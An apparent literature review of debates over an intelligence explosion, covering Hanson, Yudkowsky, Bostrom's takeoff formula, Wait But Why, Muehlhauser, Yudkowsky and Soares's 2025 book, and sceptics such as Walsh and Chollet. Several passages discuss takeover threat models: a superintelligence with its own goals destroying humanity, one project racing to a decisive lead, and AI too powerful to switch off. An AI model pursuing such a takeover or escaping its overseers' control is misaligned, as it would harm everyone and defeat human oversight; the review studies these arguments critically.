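In an online discussion, *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a reader complained that the chapter spends too little time on software, because many computing problems may have no fast solution, no matter who looks for one. Like McDermott's objection to Chalmers, this is a better argument against unlimited improvement than against large improvement, because results about how hard problems are to compute usually concern the hardest cases.

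If the first machine needs a supercomputer, people could perhaps make hundreds of copies within a couple of years, but not a million. Loosemore and Goertzel say this would only slow the beginning, because hardware gets cheaper and the machines would help to improve it. That assumes the feedback is already strong enough to keep growing. Their better argument is that one machine that became a world expert could be copied at once to make a whole team of experts. Current AI development supports this argument, because training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one can usually run many copies.

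Their answers about communication are mostly sound. Separate machines could divide research into parts and would seldom have to wait for one another. A single machine might have a problem if every part of its working memory had to connect to every other part, since doubling the parts would roughly quadruple the connections. But it could still think faster before it thought more deeply. The speed of light is no obstacle in the range they discuss. Neurons operate on a scale of about a thousandth of a second, so a machine a thousand times faster would operate on a scale of a millionth. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could still fill a large building.

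The futurist Peter Bishop, whose commentary follows the essay, questioned its starting point, arguing that people do not understand their own design and might build an intelligent machine without understanding that either, especially if it were a neural network. This was a good prediction of language models, whose developers cannot fully explain how they work. But those developers still improve them by changing the training and measuring the results, and a machine could do the same, so Loosemore and Goertzel assume more than they need to. Bishop also doubted the rate of improvement, noting that the only case of one intelligent species creating another intelligence would have taken about 50,000 years. That is a reason to be cautious about the word "explosion", but a single slow case is weak evidence of what faster minds would do.

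### Hanson's objection: one system or a whole economy?

An intelligence explosion could overcome all of Sandberg's limits and still not happen inside one machine. This was the subject of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which they held on a blog. Hanson was not defending slow growth. He thought machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double in months or weeks, but he doubted that a single project could go from obscurity to dominating the world while everybody else stood still. His argument runs:

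1. Ability grows mostly through a great many small innovations, each useful for a narrow range of tasks.
2. People and companies all over the economy make these innovations, and they spread through trade, imitation and changes of job.
3. Any one project therefore gets most of its improvements from others.
4. A project that relied only on its own improvements would fall behind, and one that kept trading with the rest would help them to keep up.

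Suppose a project makes 1 per cent of the world's improvements in AI and takes the other 99 per cent from elsewhere. If it becomes ten times as productive, it makes 10 improvements for every 99 that others make. It would have to become 99 times as productive to match them.

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with short replies, quotes Hanson's comparison of a mind to a city. Hanson argued that both have so many interdependent parts that they "best improve gradually", because nobody knows enough to redesign the whole. In another post, he imagined someone discovering a theory of "betterness", using it to become better at everything, including theories of betterness, and soon ruling the world. The story is absurd because no such theory exists, and Hanson suspected that "intelligence" was a similar word for a large collection of separate skills. He made an exception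 for artificially hobbled systems, where removing the restriction can improve many abilities at once.

His best historical case in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team developed the computer mouse. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help them build better tools, and so on. The team built remarkable tools but did not leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was incomplete because the tools never improved the brains that did the hardest part of the work. That distinction is fair, but it means that helpful tools are not enough for an explosion unless the machine also takes over the difficult thinking.

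Yudkowsky's main reply was that economic history is a poor guide, because the same human brains did the innovating throughout. He thought the evolution of those brains was a better guide. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only people build cities. If a modest change in design made so much difference once, a few insights might do so again. An AI that found them could rewrite itself, which no species or company has been able to do.

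In *How Far Can AI Jump?*, which *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes, Katja Grace, who later founded AI Impacts, suggested that people took over from other species because species share almost no useful information. Companies can copy each other's methods in a way that chimpanzees cannot copy human genes. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that an AI might keep its improvements secret, and that engineers couldn't install them in their own brains anyway. Secrecy does give a project an advantage. If it uses everyone else's 99 improvements and keeps its own 10 to itself, it gains 109 while the others gain 99. This lead of about 10 per cent could grow if the project used it to become still more productive, or disappear if somebody left for a competitor.

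The page's reply to Hanson himself is more interesting because it accepts his picture of innovation. It claims that an explosion doesn't need one great breakthrough, only an AI that can quickly find thousands of small improvements. If one company could run as many AI researchers as there are human researchers in the rest of the world, it would contain an economy of its own. Hanson could then be right that progress comes in small steps but wrong that nobody could get far ahead. Whether a company could do so would depend on how much of the world's computing it controlled and how well it kept its secrets.

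Hanson had not changed his mind by 2014, when he responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a blog post called "I Still Don't Get Foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion). He wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more.

Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. The same general training method improves a model at translation, programming and mathematics together, a broader improvement than Hanson led people to expect. But several companies now use the method, and they have stayed close to one another in capability, as he predicted.

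Hanson's commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon addresses their third claim and does not make this argument. He says their worry has little to do with AI, because change has been speeding up for a very long time, so each generation lives to see more powerful descendants whose values it dislikes. He calls people who would halt progress until they could fix their descendants' values "value totalitarians". He also points out that their plan requires every team to agree on good values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. The second is much more realistic if Yudkowsky is right about one project racing ahead.

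### The charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, who had also criticised Chalmers in the symposium, wrote the harshest chapter in the book with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord's 2011 abstract of the chapter, accuses believers in the singularity of fideism, which means believing something momentous with no evidence, or even against it.

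"Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic" compares the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, because in both cases people believe in an important event that is far away in time and that they have not seen. The paper allows three possible grounds for such a belief. A rationalist has a valid deductive argument for it, an empiricist has perceived the event directly, and a fideist has little or no evidence. The strongest form of rationalism, which Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello hold, requires premises that are certain, while the weakest requires only that each premise is probable. The paper concludes that Good's argument fails even the weakest standard, and that believers are fideists whether or not the singularity happens.

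The strongest standard is too strict for any future event. Nobody can prove from certain premises that a major earthquake will strike California this century, and nobody has perceived it, but a seismologist who expects one is not relying on faith. The weakest standard is too lenient, because a believer could meet it and still probably be wrong. If an argument has three premises and each has a 60 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is only 22 per cent.

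The classification also assumes that people either believe in the singularity or don't. Somebody who gives it a 10 per cent chance, as Nielsen's calculation would allow, needs only enough evidence to support that estimate. The charge is fairer against writers who claim more, such as Good, who uses the word "unquestionably", or Loosemore and Goertzel, who say it should not be in serious doubt that a human-level machine would lead to an intelligence explosion.

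To rebut the charge on its own terms, an advocate needs a valid argument whose premises are all probable. Chalmers supplied the valid argument, and its premise that there will be human-level AI is now much more plausible than it was. The difficult premise is still that the gains from one machine to the next won't shrink too fast. Showing that this is probable would require evidence about how much more research each improvement takes, which Yudkowsky took up in his 2013 paper on returns.

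Bringsjord and Bringsjord's own evidence was that a bright toddler used language far better than any machine. In a commentary elsewhere in Eden and colleagues' edited volume, Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors dismissed Apple's Siri as "cute, but not much more". They said they would take notice when a machine could debate them sensibly in real time, and they considered it embarrassing that no computer could turn a description of a task into a program that provably did it. Language models can now hold such a debate and write programs from plain descriptions, though usually without a proof that the programs are correct. Anyone who counted the toddler as evidence against the singularity in 2011 should count these models as evidence for at least its first step.

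A commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* made a simpler version of the complaint, that a forecast several decades ahead with no milestones on the way is just a wild guess. Another reader responded with milestones, including machines that understand questions in ordinary language, programs that fix bugs automatically, and chatbots that pass for people. This was a better reply than any argument about the nature of faith, because the milestones were things people could expect to see if human-level AI was coming, and many of them have since been reached. None was for the explosion itself, such as an AI system whose work on its successor makes each new generation arrive sooner than the last.

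## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the popular introductions that followed

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether each generation of machines would arrive sooner than the last. He asks how long machines would take to go from matching people to being radically superintelligent, a transition he calls the takeoff. This is separate from the question of when machines will match people, so someone could think that human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a few days.

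Bostrom defines the takeoff as beginning when a machine matches an ordinary adult in a developed country in 2014, with the information and technology available to that adult. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity was that year. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could respond to a slow takeoff with treaties and new laws, but a fast one might be over before anybody noticed it.

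Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, though he concedes that nothing has ever transformed the world so completely in a few years, let alone a few hours. The agricultural and industrial revolutions come closest, and they took decades to millennia.

### Effort divided by difficulty

His argument is built around one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

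Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the next gain in intelligence is to achieve. The effort comes from the machine, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine contributes more than everyone else combined, and each gain in its intelligence adds noticeably to the effort behind the next.

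Suppose that the machine does all the work and that its effort equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. The outcome then depends on the difficulty, R, where k is a constant:

- If the difficulty stays the same, R = k and dI/dt = I/k. The solution is I = e^(t/k), which is exponential growth.
- If the difficulty falls as 1/I, R = k/I and dI/dt = I²/k. The solution is I = k/(k − t), which is hyperbolic growth and reaches infinity when t = k.
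- If the difficulty rises as I², R = kI² and dI/dt = 1/(kI). The solution is I = √(1 + 2t/k), which keeps growing but more and more slowly.

Here are the doublings if the first takes a year in every case, with one more case added for comparison:

| Difficulty of the next gain | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
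| Rises as I | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| Rises as I² | 12, 48, 192, 768 |

In general, if the difficulty is proportional to I^a, each doubling takes 2^a times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter only if a is negative, that is, if improvement gets easier as the machine improves. In all four cases an increasingly intelligent machine applies all its intelligence to its own design, so the feedback loop alone does not produce an explosion.

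Bostrom works through examples of constant and falling difficulty but not of rising difficulty, though he says many other trajectories are possible. In his example of falling difficulty, outsiders apply a constant effort and the machine's ability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. Constant effort can produce steady doublings only if the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to the machine's ability. At the crossover, the machine's own effort equals that of the outsiders, so the total effort has doubled. If the difficulty keeps falling at the same rate relative to ability, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, the machine becomes a thousand times more capable within 18 months, and the formula gives it infinite ability at 18 months.

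This result depends on the outsiders' effort having been constant, and in computing it was not. Kurzweil's own account shows that the research behind each doubling grew enormously. If the effort had doubled every 18 months along with the machine's ability, the same record of steady doublings would mean that the difficulty was constant. If the outsiders' effort then kept doubling at that rate, the machine's help would shorten the next doubling to about ten months, but later ones would lengthen again towards 18 months. Growth would speed up for a while, with no final date. Nobody can distinguish these cases without knowing how much work went into the doublings.

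### Why Bostrom expects the difficulty to be low

Bostrom thinks intelligence is hard to raise by some routes. Better diets have already removed most severe nutritional deficiencies, and embryo selection can't work faster than children grow up. The vast effort to make organisations more efficient improves humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year.

He thinks machines are different because the difficulty may fall just as they reach human level. Whole brain emulation is his clearest example. To make the first emulation, scientists would need to scan a brain in extreme detail, perhaps with a warehouse full of machines. To improve it, programmers could add neurons to one region and see what happened. The difficulty would rise again once they had made the easy improvements, but by then the emulation might be far more intelligent than us.

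For other kinds of AI, he describes three ways a system's algorithms might seem to improve suddenly. A project could lack a single insight until everything else was ready, so that the machine passed human level as soon as that insight was found. A system's general reasoning might also improve unnoticed for years while its specialised tricks still gave better answers, until the general reasoning overtook them. The third way comes from Yudkowsky, who thinks people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point, and a machine might take only a month or so to get from one to the other.

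Even if its algorithms were hard to improve, the machine could still improve by gaining knowledge or hardware. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer, and could master the Library of Congress within weeks. If it ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. He calls such unused resources an overhang.

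He expects the effort to grow as well. A machine that reached human level would first attract more researchers and money, then supply most of the effort itself. But he can't rule out a slow takeoff, because the first such machine might need a supercomputer too expensive to duplicate, and Moore's law might have ended by then.

The speed of a takeoff matters to Bostrom partly because it affects whether one project could leave all the others behind, which Hanson doubted. In six races for important twentieth-century technologies, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, the leader was between one month and five years ahead of its nearest rival. A lead of months would be decisive in a fast takeoff but probably not in a slow one.

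A six-month lead could also be decisive in a moderate takeoff that speeds up near the end. If each project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, the leader would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. If the last stage took three years instead, the rival would be well past the crossover by the time the leader finished.

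### Objections to the chapter

Katja Grace led an online reading group on the book in 2014. In her notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, she sets out the argument in ten steps and includes assumptions that Bostrom needs but does not state. In a shorter form it runs:

1. By definition, intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by difficulty.
2. When AI reaches human level, the difficulty will probably fall or hold steady and the effort will rise.
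3. Effort will stay high relative to difficulty until the crossover.
4. Either that is enough for explosive growth by itself, or the crossover is close.
5. After the crossover, the effort will grow with the machine's own ability.
6. The difficulty will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.
7. So the whole takeoff will probably last between minutes and years.

Grace doubts that the argument works and thinks the fourth step is the most controversial. Her example of Google shows that a very useful tool can be far from sustaining its own improvement. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05 per cent of their working time. The next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. To get near the crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its employees use, including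 help with their thinking.

She also looked for evidence that extra money speeds up research. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, yet she found surprisingly little sign of the increase in measures of the technologies' progress. She had looked at only one field, and money is not the same as good-quality effort, but the second step requires this kind of evidence.

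The doubt about diminishing returns is entirely about the sixth step, which Bostrom discusses least. His reasons for expecting low difficulty apply mainly to the period around human level. A machine can read the Library of Congress only once, and after it has done so and bought the hardware, any further improvement has to come from something else. Thorstad has since criticised Bostrom on this point in detail.

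The overhangs may not exist by then. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that could read extremely fast would reach human level without already having read most of the internet. This was a good prediction. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of text while the models were still far below human level in most respects, so the gain from reading came early and gradually. Developers also buy as much hardware as they can get. Bostrom's argument about hardware still partly holds, because the owner of a trained model can usually run many copies of it.

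Another reader defended Bostrom by pointing out that a machine with superhuman memory and reading speed needs only human-level reasoning to surpass us. That is true, and it makes human-level AI more formidable than it sounds, but it doesn't show that the machine's next improvement would come any faster.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, attacked the comparison with animals and with Einstein. He argued that elephants have much larger brains than mice without being superintelligent by comparison, and that nobody knows enough about what separates Einstein from the village idiot to say how hard the next step up would be. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that computers could have far greater advantages than any animal has over another. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. This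 is a strong reply about speed. On quality of thought, MIRI answers that if the chance mixing of genes in a single generation can produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering should be able to go much further. That makes a mind better than Einstein's plausible, but it doesn't show how hard each step towards it would be.

MIRI grants in a footnote that if a discovery needed a huge particle accelerator, the time and materials to build one might matter more than how fast the machine thought. Bostrom's formula does not easily represent this kind of delay, because it implies that doubling the effort always doubles the progress at a given difficulty. It can represent an experiment that takes a year whatever anyone does only if the difficulty rises in proportion to the effort. Bostrom says that growth would be slower where it depended on building things, but he expects superintelligence to shorten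 those delays too.

### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky (2013) asks the same question in terms of investment. A machine can use its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls the resulting gains the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and thinks the case for an explosion depends on how large they are. He complains that hardly anyone since Good had tried to model this formally.

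Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When Fermi pulled out a control rod far enough to raise k to 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons were released late, by atoms that took time to break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky says the pile is an illustration rather than an argument, and he admits that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation.

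He then describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. Engineers can build a machine as clever as von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one, and life goes on much as before for centuries.
- In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributes roughly to Hanson, machines gradually take over the economy's thinking. Growth speeds up a great deal, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year, but no single machine leaves the world behind.
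- In an "intelligence explosion", a machine can improve itself quickly without waiting for new chip factories, and each improvement pays for more than one further improvement.

To see how the fizzle happens, suppose that 1,000 units of work bring a return equal to their base-10 logarithm, which is 3. If the machine adds those 3 units to its work, the return on 1,003 units is 3.0013. Adding 3.0013 units to the original 1,000, instead of 3, increases the return by almost nothing. Such a machine improves itself and then stops, although it never runs out of ideas.

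Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion. His main evidence is that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance in the human line. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote and develops the argument later in the paper.

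The evidence counts against the steepest diminishing returns, because if every advance had needed ten times as much selection as the last, humans would hardly have had time to evolve. But evolution improved brains without using them to design better ones, and human engineers may find different steps easy or hard. The argument also doesn't extend above the human level, where nothing has evolved.

The paper is more useful for its proposal about how to conduct the debate, which a sceptic could accept in full. Yudkowsky wants everyone involved to state a curve for the returns and say which past observations, whether from chess programs, computer chips or human evolution, would refute it.

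### Tim Urban's Wait But Why

Far more people met these ideas through Wait But Why's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay by the blogger Tim Urban. The essay draws on Kurzweil for the law of accelerating returns and much of its optimism about what superintelligence could do for us, and on Bostrom for the dangers and the idea that a machine might pass from human level to superintelligence very quickly. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has listed the essay as a core reading.

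Urban added stories to explain accelerating progress. In one, he imagines bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock of cars and telephones might kill him. To do the same to somebody else, the man would have to fetch a person from about 12,000 BC, before farming, because someone from 1500 would not be shocked enough. A hunter-gatherer from 12,000 BC would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban calls the amount of change needed to kill someone a "Die Progress Unit", and each unit has taken much less time than the one before.

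This is easier to remember than Kurzweil's graphs, and ordinary life in 1750 probably was more like life in 1500 than in 2015. But nobody can measure a Die Progress Unit, and Urban gets his dates by looking for a shock on either side of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. His argument is also, in Yudkowsky's classification, one for accelerating change rather than for machines that redesign themselves.

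Urban tells another story about those machines, and *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a blog post about the essay, includes it. After decades of work, a computer understands the world as well as a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, and 90 minutes later it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban adds that we have no word for an IQ of 12,952.

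The precision of Urban's numbers is part of the joke, but they are inconsistent. Average IQ is 100, so a score of 12,952 is about 130 times the average, not 170,000 times. IQ tests also score people relative to one another, and 12,952 would be more than 850 standard deviations above the mean. MIRI quotes a passage in which Bostrom considers a machine with an IQ of 6,455 and concludes that we would have "no idea" what it could do. It might only have a set of tricks for solving intelligence tests. Bostrom's warning did not carry over into popular writing, and Urban is not the only popular writer to use such figures. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *The Intelligence Explosion* by the filmmaker James Barrat contains a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than people.

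### Muehlhauser's corrections

In May 2015 Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, went through the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He says that he agrees with Urban in general and thinks the essay is probably among the most widely read introductions since Kurzweil's book. He made his corrections as someone who shared Urban's conclusion that superintelligence was important and dangerous.

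Urban wrote that many thinkers in the field expected a very quick move from human-level AI to superintelligence. Muehlhauser agrees that many do, but points out that they are a minority, as the expert survey Urban used also shows. The majority of those surveyed could be wrong, but a newcomer who reads only that many experts expect a fast takeoff will naturally assume that most do.

He corrects the 90-minute story by pointing out that much knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process. For a fast enough machine, even a one-second experiment is slow. The objection applies most strongly to the theory of physics the machine produces within an hour. A machine might invent such a theory by thinking about existing data, but if several theories fitted the data equally well, it would need new experiments to choose between them.

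Urban also wrote that scientists had recently emulated the brain of a millimetre-long flatworm, and that an ant and then a mouse might soon follow. Muehlhauser replied only, "No we haven't." Urban had used the worm as the first point on an exponential curve leading to a human brain, so the correction leaves that curve without any data. Muehlhauser expected brain scanning and neuroscience to lag far behind computing power, and suspected that almost no neuroscientist thought people could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030, Urban's optimistic date.

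Several smaller corrections also weaken some claims in Urban's essay. The median date of 2040 for human-level AI came from combining surveys that included many people who were not AI scientists, and the most cited AI scientists gave 2050. Urban praised Kurzweil's forecasting record, but the article he linked to relied on Kurzweil's own grading of his predictions. Economists and others dispute whether technology in general has been speeding up, though Muehlhauser thinks most of the essay doesn't depend on that claim.

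Urban wrote that most models for reaching human-level AI involved self-improvement. Muehlhauser replied, "They do? Says who?" Muehlhauser thought people would do most of the engineering until shortly before human-level AI, and that self-improvement would take over mainly afterwards.

Urban used artificial neural networks as an example. Muehlhauser thought they were probably a poor example of the brain-inspired ideas that human-level AI would need, since they imitate the brain only in the most basic sense. But language models, which have come closer to human-level AI than anything else, are neural networks, so Urban's example was better than Muehlhauser's correction.

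### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Ten years later Yudkowsky wrote a popular introduction of his own with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is mainly about danger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban on building one. They need to show that it is feasible as well, which they do more briefly, partly in the book and partly in an online supplement. Put together, their case is roughly this:

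1. Machines already surpass people in some narrow fields, such as chess.
2. Not long ago machines could not draw, talk or write code, and now they can.
3. Developers do not need to understand intelligence to produce it, because they grow AI models by training instead of designing them part by part.
4. If obstacles remain, researchers will probably overcome them, as they usually have.
5. An AI that is good enough to help substantially with building better AI may start a feedback loop before people could build superintelligence directly.
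6. So somebody will build superintelligence at some point, and people may have less than ten years to prepare.

The third step is the best of these. Allen and Greaves thought progress would have to wait until scientists understood the brain, but training has let developers avoid much of that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe knowledge about how intelligence works as "dismal", and say that o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was still shallow in some ways compared with a twelve-year-old. Neither admission contradicts their conclusion if training can produce abilities that nobody understands.

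The other steps are weaker. Researchers have solved many problems in AI, but some took decades longer than they expected, so the fourth step supports "at some point" much better than it supports ten years. For the fifth step, Yudkowsky and Soares call a feedback cycle "a possibility and indeed an expectation". They suggest that today's AI may lack something comparable to whatever separated people from other animals, and that an AI that acquired it might pull ahead quickly. This is Yudkowsky's old argument from human evolution. It is a reason to take a sudden jump seriously, but it doesn't help estimate how likely one is.

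One online reviewer complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never argue that machines can be intelligent and only insist that they will be. He said that AI finds correlations in data, which is useful for chess or predicting protein shapes, but that nobody has shown this can lead to original ideas. A reader replied that the book's title begins with "If" because the book is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, and that many experts already accept that somebody could. A third participant answered that Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, which makes little sense if superintelligence is unlikely for many decades.

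The third participant is right that feasibility is part of the case for a ban, though a fairly small probability might be enough if the result would be extinction. The reviewer's argument about correlations is weaker, because what matters is what the process can produce, whatever one calls it. Another reviewer, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, observed that AI was already doing original research in limited contexts.

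That second review is more useful to a sceptic because the reviewer agrees with about half of the book. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with its own goals could destroy humanity, but complains of having to reconstruct half the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend the assumption that any smarter-than-human AI built soon must have long-term goals. The reviewer guesses that the companies will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent in general.

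The reviewer in The Argument thought the weakest part was the claim that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. This claim matters because, if it is true, waiting for further warning signs would be too risky. But the reviewer also says the evidence does not support people who think superintelligence is impossible, since AI models keep improving rapidly on every available measure.

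Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sudden jump more firmly. They work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the outcome. Most of their essay is about whether AI would have dangerous motives, but they also deny that there is a sharp line between a time when AI is too weak to threaten anyone and one when it is too strong to stop. They point out that Microsoft is far too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, long enough for people to find problems and fix them.

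Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered a similar objection in their supplement by comparing AI to dragons. If people tried to enslave young dragons, the speed at which the dragons grew up would hardly matter, because the adults would roast their owners either way. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help people to tame them. They are right that the comparison assumes its conclusion. But their own examples, cars, aeroplanes and language models, are all weaker than the people who improve them, so they don't show that the middle range will last long enough.

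Commenters objected to their demand for evidence, arguing that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of examples today proves little and a logical argument should still count. This is a fair defence of the claim that something could happen. It works less well for a claim about speed, which depends on quantities, because logic alone can't show whether a machine would take an hour or a century to make its next improvement.

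### What the popular versions leave out

Bostrom's formula makes it possible to see what Urban's 90 minutes assume. Growth by a factor of 170,000 is about 17.4 doublings, so at a steady pace each takes a little over five minutes. That is the case of constant difficulty. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes just as long but the difficulty changes as the machine improves:

| Difficulty of the next gain | Time to become 170,000 times more intelligent |
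|---|---|
| Stays the same | 90 minutes |
| Rises as I | about 20 months |
| Rises as I² | about 95,000 years |

Every row describes a machine that doubles its intelligence in its first five minutes. A sceptic can accept that beginning and still reject the ending, but only by arguing that further improvements get harder, and nothing in the story prompts the reader to consider this. Urban had to simplify for a general audience and could hardly include differential equations, but one sentence saying that each improvement might be harder than the last would have been enough.

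Yudkowsky knew the problem well, having named the fizzle and the combustion himself. In 2013 he wanted both sides to commit to curves that past evidence could refute. The 2025 book says to expect a feedback loop, but it does not offer a comparable range of cases in which the loop fades out or only speeds up the economy. Whether or not readers are persuaded, they would have trouble saying which fact about the world would settle the matter.

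## Introductions by sceptics: Walsh, Chollet, Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor

Sceptics have also written introductions, and the best known don't depend on the claim that machines can't match people. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass us within 30 or 40 years. But in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. He disagrees with Good and Bostrom about what happens after machines reach human level, and most later sceptics have concentrated on the same step.

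### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. Only two of his six arguments would rule this out if their premises were true.

One of Walsh's objections is diminishing returns. AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then stall. Walsh points out that if the gains halve with each generation, even endless improvement stays below a fixed limit.

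The other, which he calls the meta-intelligence argument, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your own ability to do it. A network that learns to recognise speech has not learned to design better networks, and as of 2016 people had made every improvement to deep learning. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

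The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made nearly the same six arguments a year before Walsh, but he then changed his mind about how strong they were. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answers them one by one. He thinks the meta-intelligence argument is probably the best of them. He replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. This is true by definition, but it doesn't apply to a machine that is superb only at recognising speech. A better reply is that developers now use language models to write code for building the next models, so skill at a task and skill at improving AI overlap more than Walsh expected. This doesn't show how much the overlap speeds up progress.

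Yampolskiy observes that diminishing returns can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. This refutes the claim that diminishing returns must hit a ceiling. But the series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10^43 terms to pass 100. Machines that improved at this rate would keep improving without limit, but too slowly for an intelligence explosion.

In his remaining arguments, Walsh denies only that an intelligence explosion is certain. The most memorable, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play quite well, and that nobody will know until someone tries it on a simulated dog. Walsh's argument works against the view that faster chips alone will produce intelligence. It has little force once a machine can do a researcher's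 job, because a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster could do far more useful work than a dog sped up by the same amount.

Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and whether the machine has to beat an average person or the cleverest who ever lived. The question is fair, though he allows that some other level might be a tipping point. Advocates can answer it without assuming that human intelligence is special. People currently do the AI research, so a machine that can do what people do can join in.

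Walsh's argument from limits is his most tentative. Physics limits every machine, and intelligence may have other limits that we haven't discovered, much as people seem unable to maintain more than about 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think we are close to such a limit and little reason to think it is far above us. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters with Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. A limit could stop an intelligence explosion only after it had begun, unless the limit was very near.

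Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Some problems get harder faster than any exponential growth in computing can keep up with. Suppose a program plans a delivery route by trying every possible order of the stops. Going from 20 stops to 21 multiplies the work by 21, so a computer that doubles in speed every year needs more than four years to add one stop. But Walsh concedes that such results usually concern the worst case, and that much of AI consists of finding good answers by rules of thumb. Delivery companies plan far longer routes without trying every order. A superintelligence would face problems it could not solve well, but it could still be much better than people at the problems that matter.

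Walsh begins by promising reasons why a singularity is "improbable" and ends by saying that we "might never witness" one. His arguments support the second claim. To support the first, he would need to show that the gains from one machine to the next shrink quickly, but his only evidence for this is the general experience of AI researchers up to 2016.

### Chollet on body and culture

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a bolder claim in the title of a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Mind Matters (2018), a website critical of claims for machine minds, reports two of his reasons. One is that intelligence extends through the body, so a human brain comes prepared for hands, a mouth and moving eyes. The other is that intelligence depends on the culture a person lives in. A mind that rewrote its own program would therefore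 change only one of the things that made it intelligent. Chollet expected human intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI but, according to Mind Matters, at a linear pace like that of other scientific achievements.

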